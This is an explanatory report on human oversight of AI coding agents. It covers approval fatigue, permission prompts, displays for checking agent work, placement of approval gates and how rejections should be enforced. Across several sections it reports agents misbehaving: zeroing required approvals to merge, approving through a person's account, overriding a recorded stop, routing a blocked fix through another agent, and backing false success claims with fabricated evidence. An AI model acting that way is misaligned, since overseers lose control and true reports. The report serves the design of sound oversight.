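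*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely cause of the testers' decline, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

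The experiment has several limits. The testers had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed that a study would never show them a real threat. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own database. The test also covered only yes-or-no decisions on single commands, so it didn't measure how well people judge a plan or a code change. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and auto mode did worse on the subtler overreach in Anthropic's March test.

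Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison doesn't rely on an artificial project, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve manually may do different work.

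### A study in which people did better

Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a very different result in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of tasks involving email, purchases and files. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested.

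One group approved or rejected every action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for the model and 40% for the rules. The gap between the people and the model is too small to be reliable.

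Several differences could explain why these people caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they reviewed were bad, while Anthropic's testers faced one bad action in a long session. The prompts also described each action in plain language, everyone had just practised on examples, and the day was short. Together, the two studies suggest that review conditions strongly affect how much people catch. They don't support a general claim that a model reviews better than a person.

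The rules helped less than one might expect because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for them to make later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because a person approved them. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

### Why a rejection rate doesn't measure quality

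Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. These rates alone don't show how much more carefully people review plans.

But a rejection rate also depends on how many requests should be rejected. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. One reviewer rejects those 10 and 20 harmless ones. Another rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have a rejection rate of 3%.

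Plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do. For example, most first drafts in Abdo and Brom's workflow failed review. Users may also reject a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea. The 39% shows that many users don't accept plans automatically, but it doesn't show how many bad plans they accept.

To measure how well reviewers judge requests, a team has to know which requests should be approved. It could plant a few bad requests among the ordinary ones, as Anthropic did, and count the bad requests that reviewers approve and the good ones they reject.

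Some people respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agent incidents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed to decide (some reports fall into both groups).

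### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

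The gap matters because a code review can't reveal everything an agent did. If the shop's development agent reads a file of passwords while looking for a setting, the finished code may contain no sign that it opened the file.

Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, so this doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that warnings alone will make people read prompts.

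Most of the developers said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were firm limits on the agents, visible actions or reversible effects.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is stopped.

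Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether the new strategy is safer, because Anthropic didn't measure how many dangerous actions either group stopped. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they disliked.

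Many interruptions are unrelated to danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and has time to act. If a development agent starts editing the wrong page, the user can stop it and discard the edits, but they are unlikely to stop a command that deletes a database in less than a second.

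The agent can also prompt supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions reach a person who may not be watching, but only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

### Three studies of checking an agent's work

People often return after an agent has finished and must decide whether to accept its result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this task with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can browse the web, run code and use files. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

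In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and read a *trace*, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Even so, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 price comparisons.

The price comparison task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many concentrated on the final result instead.

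The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants saw a finished task and had to judge whether the answer was correct.

| Display | What it showed | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when the answer was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
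| Specification | Requirements the answer had to meet, and assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this, because a mistake within one step can be hard to notice when the sequence of steps looks sensible. The specification display led people to check the outcome, but some felt lost without the steps and went back to the full trace. Each display had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

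For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace in one display. Users could click on a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
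| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The time saving was larger but also uncertain, because so few people took part. The rise in misplaced confidence was the clearest of the three effects, though only narrowly.

One possible cause is the green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers added these ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick. Software that turned an agent's report into a checklist would have the same weakness.

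These participants judged answers to questions about the web, not code. Code might be easier to check because a programmer can run a test. But the shop's owner would probably have to rely on a summary, and sensible steps could reassure the owner in the same way.

### Shortcuts that developers use

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents for professional work in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers supervised agents by setting limits and instructions beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched an agent work, possibly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result.

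That review was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer needed a long time to change a font size in an agent's program. Each correction also created more reading, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault. To keep up, the developers relied on four shortcuts, shown here with examples from the password reset:

| Shortcut | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
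| Treat the plan as a record of what the agent did | The plan includes logging out other devices, so the owner assumes the code does it | The agent may have left out the step |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Every test of the reset passes | No test uses a forged web address |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | The list of changed files looks right | A time limit of 24 hours instead of 30 minutes is easy to overlook |
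| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The owner doesn't know how to store a token safely | The owner is least able to spot a mistake here |

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt safer when the agents agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

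Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some are safer than others. Relying on tests is reasonable if a person has checked what they cover, but a plan written before the work began can't show what the agent did afterwards.

The interviews cover how developers say they work and don't measure how many faults they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Developers who now give agents longer tasks may watch those agents differently.

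### More code to review

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, produced the survey report, and CodeRabbit sponsored it. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies believe that human review can't keep up.

Half of the respondents said each developer now opened at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

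In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% understood the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far a change could affect the rest of the system.

Among the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code those same agents had written. The figure doesn't show whether the agents used a fresh session, which would reduce their bias towards their own work. Many of these organisations must also be among the 82% with manual review, so people may also have checked the code.

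All these figures are respondents' opinions about their own workplaces. Only 22% said their organisations counted the defects that reached users, so few could check whether their reviews were getting worse.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, asking a person to review more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this idea with a simulation. A program called a guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a simulated person, whose reliability falls as reviews accumulate:

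reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − capacity))

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and capacity is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each review after that lowers reliability by 0.02, so it falls to 0.6 after 45 reviews and to its minimum of 0.2 after 65, where it stays.

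If the guard sends too few actions to the reviewer, it lets dangerous ones run by itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan tried different thresholds to find the share that let the least danger through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
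|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions.

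Turan assumed reviewer fatigue rather than measuring it. The formula makes reliability fall with each extra review, so reviewing everything can turn out worse than reviewing less. Anthropic's testers give some support for a decline, but they started at about 17%, whereas the simulation starts at 100%. A real reviewer might also recover after a break, which the formula doesn't allow.

The best shares of 64% and 72% shouldn't guide a real team, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels. In ordinary work, nearly all actions are harmless, so the best share would probably be much lower. A request for approval uses up attention that a later request may need, even when the answer is yes.

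### What a reviewer should see

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Prompts to approve file edits or plans usually give people more information to judge by.

The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A better approval prompt would state the result: "This deletes 12 files. Version control can restore 9 of them. The other 3 have no copy." These numbers should come from software that inspects the files, not from the agent, because an agent that misunderstands its command will also describe it wrongly.

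Before accepting the finished password reset, the owner needs a different kind of summary:

| What to show | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Each requirement, with evidence | The link works once. A test opened it twice, and the second attempt failed. | A reasonable process can hide a wrong result |
| Assumptions | "Other devices" includes the phone app. | The agent may have made a choice the owner would reject |
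| What the agent couldn't find or check | Nobody has tested the reset with the real mail service. | Missing evidence can look like success |
| Changes since the last review | The security repair changed two files. | Reviewers otherwise have to reread everything |
| Who a mistake would affect, and how to undo it | Every customer could use the new page. The owner can switch it off but can't recall emails. | Reviewers often lack the context to judge the possible damage |

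Requirements and assumptions have the best support, since people in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did best with them. The third study gives reason for caution in presenting them. A requirement should get a tick only when a test or a person has confirmed it. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the summary should mark the requirement as unconfirmed. Each entry should also link to its evidence, so the owner can check a doubtful one without reading the whole trace.

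The owner also needs more choices than yes or no. Participants in the first study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent stopped for approval. If the summary assumes that "other devices" means only web browsers, the owner should be able to correct that line and send the work back without rejecting the whole feature or writing a new request.

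## Where human approval gates should sit

Clear summaries make approval requests easier to judge but don't reduce their number. A pipeline should require approval only where the benefit of a person's decision is likely to outweigh the burden of getting it.

### Before an action, afterwards, or at a warning sign

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways to involve a person:

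| Type | How it works | Example from the password reset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The agent stops until a person answers | The owner approves the release before customers can use it | Work waits, and the person may approve without thinking |
| Review afterwards | The agent acts, and a person inspects the result before work continues | The owner reads the help page after the agent has saved it | It can't prevent harm that has already happened |
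| Escalation | The agent works alone until a risk signal appears | The agent stops after three failed repairs | If no signal appears, nobody looks |

Whether an action needs human approval depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it. Under the scheme in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent can read and search freely. It can make recoverable changes without waiting, but it notifies the user, who can reverse them. It must wait for approval before it deletes data, spends money or publishes anything. The scheme treats sending an email as recoverable, which is reasonable for a test message to the owner but not for a message to every customer.

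Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late for consent to matter. They would put checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. They examined 63 public papers and documents on agents, and only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were. The count covers what developers publish, so it doesn't show how many products have checkpoints.

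The most reliable signals for escalating to a human are events that software can detect, such as a change to the login code, a repair limit being reached, or two contradictory reviews. An agent's confidence is a weaker signal, because an agent with a false belief may be confident enough not to escalate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests that a harness could stop asking about a type of action that the user always approves. This is risky without other evidence that the action is safe. Given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, a long record of approvals may only show that the user approved requests without reading them.

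### When failed runs go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, looking for the earliest fault that led to each failure and for anything in the record that contradicted it.

The median fault arose 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained contrary evidence before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent noticed the evidence and carried on. One noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

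A model annotated the runs, and the study doesn't measure its agreement with human annotators following the same instructions. Most of the tasks were general research questions, not software development. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it excludes any that an agent rescued by acting on the evidence. The 88% therefore probably overstates how often agents ignore such evidence.

Wang and colleagues cite a larger study that is closer to a software pipeline. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, analysed 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025 and three harnesses. In this study, a model drafted the annotations and two people checked every failed run. Of the 1,184 failures, these were the typical stages:

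| Stage | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the error that decides the outcome | 7 |
| The agent can no longer recover | about 12 |
| The first visible sign of trouble appears | about 16 |
| The run ends | 27 |

Each median comes from a separate distribution. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step. "No recovery" means the agent never corrected the error, so a person might still have been able to help.

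In one run, an agent's command to move into a project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came 21 steps later, when the agent tried to commit the work to version control. Permission prompts would have helped little, because each command looked harmless. False assumptions like this one caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, and ignoring a stated requirement caused another 14.9%.

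Zhao and colleagues also tested a monitor, a separate model that read the first part of a run and judged whether the agent was already past recovery. It caught 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when it had only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%. A pipeline that relies on such a monitor to escalate would therefore miss most failures, and a reviewer needs the specification to recognise many of them.

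Early errors are better handled by settling important assumptions before the run and checking the result independently afterwards than by having a person watch the first seven steps. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, so stopping it at every mistake would interrupt a lot of good work. A failed run on the agent's own branch is also easy to discard. The independent check matters because agents supported false claims of success with fabricated evidence in 26% of the failed runs.

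The 95-run study supports the same priorities. In its model-generated annotations, an independent reviewer of the evidence could have addressed the fault in 74% of runs, a task definition fixed at the start in 67%, and human review in 33%. The annotations never list human review as the most direct remedy. These percentages are informed guesses, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

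### When a gate is worth its cost

A gate pays when:

p × d × (later loss − present loss) > cost of the gate

Here *p* is the chance that the work contains a serious fault, and *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices it. The later loss is what would be lost if the fault got through, and the present loss is what would be lost in dealing with it at the gate. The cost of the gate includes the reviewer's time and any harm from waiting.

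Three illustrative cases show how much the answer can vary:

| Gate | p | d | Later loss minus present loss | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.5 hours | 1.14 hours | 0.25 hours |
| One routine command | 0.001 | 0.136 | 20 hours | About 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Deployment | 0.02 | 0.5 | 200 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |

The 0.136 is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, and the other inputs are invented. In the first case, a missing requirement might take half an hour to fix in the specification but 10 hours after agents have built the feature. In the third case, the shop might spend 200 hours investigating a faulty release, repairing it and helping customers.

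The specification and deployment gates would be worthwhile even with a fairly poor reviewer, since each breaks even when the reviewer notices about 13% of serious faults. Each approval prompt for a routine command results in a net loss of about five seconds.

The 20-hour loss in the second case assumes that someone can repair the damage. If the command could instead delete customer records that have no backup, a loss equivalent to 2,000 hours, the prompt would save about 16 minutes on average, far more than the 15 seconds it takes. With these values of *p* and *d*, the prompt saves more time than it takes once the loss exceeds about 31 hours.

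But a gate can save more time than it takes and still give poor protection. If a dangerous command would cause a 2,000-hour loss, the expected loss with the prompt is still about 1.7 hours per command, because the reviewer misses most dangerous commands. A backup that reduced the damage to 20 hours would cut the expected loss to 72 seconds per command, even without a prompt. The shop should therefore make the backup first, and withhold access to the records if the agent doesn't need them.

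### How extra gates weaken the others

Each additional gate can lower *d*. If *d* is 5%, the share that Anthropic's testers blocked late in long sessions, the routine prompt saves less than four seconds.

The prompts could also weaken more important gates. Answering a hundred of them would take the owner 25 minutes and save about 16. If they tired the owner enough to lower *d* at the deployment gate from 0.5 to 0.4, that gate would save 24 minutes less. Nobody has measured whether fatigue carries over from prompts to releases, but the possibility is a reason not to judge each gate separately.

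An automatic check placed before the reviewer also changes the result, because it removes many faults the reviewer might have caught. Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed. At those rates, asking a person about each routine command that auto mode had allowed would save less than half a second.

The formula has several limits. It leaves out the cost of rejecting good work. It also treats a rare disaster as equal to many small losses with the same average, which is wrong for a shop that couldn't survive the disaster. And some losses fall on customers, who have no say in how much risk the owner takes.

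Estimates of *p* also depend on what people count as serious. Turan had a model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a team should still write down what it counts as a serious fault before it compares gates.

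### Five places for a gate

Consider a low-risk change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the help page, and a high-risk one, such as the password reset:

| Gate | Low-risk change | High-risk change |
|---|---|---|
| After specification | None, because the request is specific enough | The owner approves the requirements and assumptions |
| After architecture | None | A specialist approves decisions that are hard to reverse |
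| Before merge | Automatic checks, with a person reviewing a sample | A specialist reviews the critical parts |
| Before deployment | Automatic release that someone can undo | The owner approves the exact version |
| Before an irreversible action | Approval for that action | Approval for that action, after a check for a safer alternative |

The *specification gate* has the strongest evidence behind it. In SPOQ's small experiment, human planning had the largest effect on defects. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, every specification and task list failed its first review. The owner can also judge a specification without understanding code. For the spelling mistake, though, even a 1% chance of a misunderstanding that takes half an hour to fix would justify only about 11 seconds of review.

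The *architecture gate* has become less important for work that agents can rebuild. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that a security review before coding used to save months of redevelopment, but Anthropic can now prototype major features in hours. Claude reviews the design documents, and a team can approve its own project if Claude rates the risk low enough. Clinton doesn't report how often that rating is wrong. A person should still approve decisions with lasting effects, such as how the database stores customer records. On a small project, the owner and a specialist could review these decisions at the same time as the specification to avoid a second interruption.

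The *merge gate* is less important when merging only adds code to a shared branch, since someone can usually reverse the change. If merging also releases the code to customers, the merge gate has to serve as the deployment gate.

The reviewer at the *deployment gate* needs supporting information, not just a yes-or-no question about whether the feature is ready. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer the change, the conditions that must hold first, the completed checks, a gradual release plan, the events that would trigger a reversal, and links to the evidence.

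A gradual release can reduce the need for approval. If the shop first offers a feature to 5% of customers, it might lose 10 hours to a fault instead of 200. The deployment gate in the worked example would then save only six minutes but require 30 minutes of review. This works when the shop can detect the fault and undo its effects. It works less well for the password reset, because switching off the page doesn't return a stolen account to its owner.

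Low-risk projects also need a *gate before an irreversible action*, because an agent can take such an action even during a small task. For example, an agent correcting a help page might decide to delete an old folder of customer uploads. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying each action by whether someone can undo it and how much damage it could do. Classes that are too broad block safe work, but very narrow ones become hard to maintain.

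Grouping similar requests can save the owner's attention, for example by letting them approve five related file changes together. A group shouldn't mix routine changes with a deletion, because the owner might approve the deletion without noticing it.

### Whether people should read all the code

The case for reading every change is that review serves several purposes. *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation* (Greiler) lists independent verification, accountable approval, risk detection and shared understanding. In Greiler's view, a team can sensibly drop human review only after replacing all of these. *party of one for code review* (Beck) gives two reasons for a programmer working alone with an agent to review code: to check that the change does what the programmer intended, and to keep the code's structure simple enough for both the programmer and the agent to modify later.

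The main objection to requiring human review of every change is that people can't keep up. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work. As teams adopted more AI, the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. The data can't show that missing reviews caused the incidents, but teams may stop following a review rule without deciding to drop it.

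Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes furthest in the other direction and argues that agents should replace mandatory human review. The argument has three steps:

1. Agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style and explain changes more cheaply than people can.
2. People who review agents' code often approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval gives false assurance while delaying the work.
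3. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the benefit shrinks as agents catch more faults.

The second step is plausible, given how developers describe their own reviews. The first has weaker support because Monperrus reports no new experiment, and much of the cited evidence measures how well agents fix bugs rather than how well they review changes.

One objection is that a reviewing agent may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus replies that a pipeline can use several models, require them to agree and let them say when they are unsure. These measures don't catch errors the models share. Another objection is that developers learn how a system works by reading one another's code. Monperrus says agents can write explanations, but accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and may need more pair programming and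 mentoring.

Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. In practice, this is close to the second position, which is to review only critical code.

Anthropic divides its code by risk and keeps human review for regulated or critical parts, according to Clinton, who says that Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code. People also check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. A new reviewing agent needs human approval for its comments until it has proved reliable, and the security team tests it by trying to insert malicious changes. Clinton estimates that the automatic reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

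Other large companies also sort changes by risk. Uber has a tool that estimates the risk of each change and directs reviewers to the riskier ones, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. DX's *what are code reviews even for* describes a system at Meta that automatically reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Developers later reversed these changes about a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. These figures suggest that Meta can identify many changes that don't need human review. They don't show that automatic review is safer than human review, because Meta had selected low- and medium-risk changes for the system.

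A risk rating can still miss a dangerous change that looks small. In the password reset, the fault that let an attacker redirect the emailed link could be a single line of code. The best safeguard is to set the level of review by what the code controls, not by the size of the change. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which documentation changes can skip human review if every file is on an approved list and the other checks pass, but changes to login code, encryption, outside libraries and privileged deployment scripts must have human review. Under that rule, a person would review the password reset however simple it looked.

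*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) adds that people who see only rare, difficult cases lose the routine practice they need to handle them. Having them review a sample of ordinary changes would help preserve that skill and measure the automatic reviewer's mistakes.

The third position is to supervise specifications and tests instead of code. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong* argues that engineers and product owners should write the specification together and let automatic checks compare the code with it. Aviator sells software for development teams, so it has a commercial interest in this approach. The approach lets people spend their time on decisions an agent can't make for them. For example, the product owner knows whether a reset should log out the phone app, even if they can't read the code that does it.

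But a specification can omit a danger, and its tests will probably omit it too, as happened with the forged web address in the password reset. The team can add a test for an attack only after someone has thought of it. Tests also reveal little about whether the code will be easy to change later.

A small case suggests that what reviewers do matters more than how many lines they read. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), two engineers at a financial technology start-up said their reviews helped most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer even though the automatic checks had passed. Both said review sometimes added little, such as when it only repeated what the automatic checks had shown. Because there were only two engineers and Manji was their manager, their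 answers are only an illustration.

For most teams, the best policy combines the second and third positions. A person approves the acceptance criteria for every important feature, and a specialist reads and tests the code that could cause serious harm. In the password reset, that includes the code for tokens, sessions and email links, but not the code for the button's colour. Osmani also considers how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that one developer will delete next week needs much less review than the shop's login system.

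### Who may approve

The approver should understand the decision and have authority over its consequences. The shop's owner can approve the specification and the release, but a security specialist should approve how tokens are stored. For high-risk work, neither should be the only reviewer of their own code. An agent can recommend a decision, but it shouldn't be able to record one in a person's name.

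At Manji's start-up, every change to the main branch needed approval from an account other than the author's. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges that weren't routine bot updates met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to agents, and no record shows which.

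The agents could also change the rule itself. On 29 September, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people and letting only people change the approval settings. The start-up hadn't yet tested these measures.

An approval should apply only to the version the person saw. At one start-up, an agent merged seven linked changes into working branches in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval was for an earlier version, and the required check hadn't started on the new one. The start-up's rule didn't cover those branches. On protected branches, GitHub cancelled approvals when the code changed, which happened 106 times in less than three weeks.

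The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues ties each approval to the exact work, the evidence the approver saw and the rules in force at the time. A separate program holds the credential for the final action, compares the approval with what is about to happen, and blocks the action if anything doesn't match. They tested parts of the design on 271,035 records of past work and on invented plans with deliberate faults, but not in a live pipeline. The design depends on keeping the credential away from the agent, which many coding tools don't do.

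The approval also has to be unambiguous. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, an agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The researchers replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent treated this as consent and added four tasks to a list the researchers had already approved. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the first agent edited them and started work within two minutes. The researchers later had the replacement reversed. A harness could prevent this by requiring the person to select one of the two options.

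Conditional approval causes a similar problem. An engineer at the start-up approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged before anyone met the condition. If something must happen before a merge, the reviewer should reject the change and state what is missing.

### What a rejection triggers

A rejection must stop the work from moving on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an *advisory gate*, which records a rejection but leaves the action possible, from an *effective gate*, which changes what can happen next.

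Abdo and Brom's workflow shows how an instruction to stop can fail. After each block of tasks, the controlling agent had to check for undeclared file changes and stop if it found any. It flagged such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of them in only four. In another case, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, but the agent continued anyway. Most of the undeclared changes came from file-synchronising software or the researchers' own requests, so they were probably harmless. Even so, the software should enforce the stop, because the agent doing the work is a poor judge of whether it may continue.

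*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a workflow for developing economic theory, pauses when a check fails and reports the reason, the severity, the stage to return to, and whether a person may override the result. The researcher can send the work back, edit it, end the run, or override the result with a recorded reason.

For the password reset, the reason for the rejection determines where the work goes:

| Reason for rejection | What happens next | New approval needed |
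|---|---|---|
| "Other devices" leaves out the phone app | The specification agent corrects the requirement, and development follows | Specification, code and release |
| A forged request still produces a dangerous link | The development agent receives the request and repairs the code | Code and release |
| The support staff don't know about the feature yet | The release waits, and the code stays the same | Release |
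| The agent wants to delete records that have no backup | The harness blocks the deletion, and the agent looks for a safer method | Any new irreversible action |

After a repair, approvals of unaffected work can remain valid. If the same problem returns after the allowed number of repairs, a person should decide whether to change the requirement, ask someone else to fix the code or drop the feature.

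The pipeline also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests sending another reminder, choosing a safe default or stopping. For a deployment or deletion, the safe default is to do nothing, so silence should never count as approval. Meanwhile, the agent can work on tasks that don't depend on the answer.

Finally, the block should apply to the action, not just to the agent that first requested it. At Anthropic, an agent that investigated incidents couldn't change code, so it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix. According to Clinton, a human review gate caught the request. If the shop's owner rejects a release, the deployment system should block that version no matter which agent submits it next.
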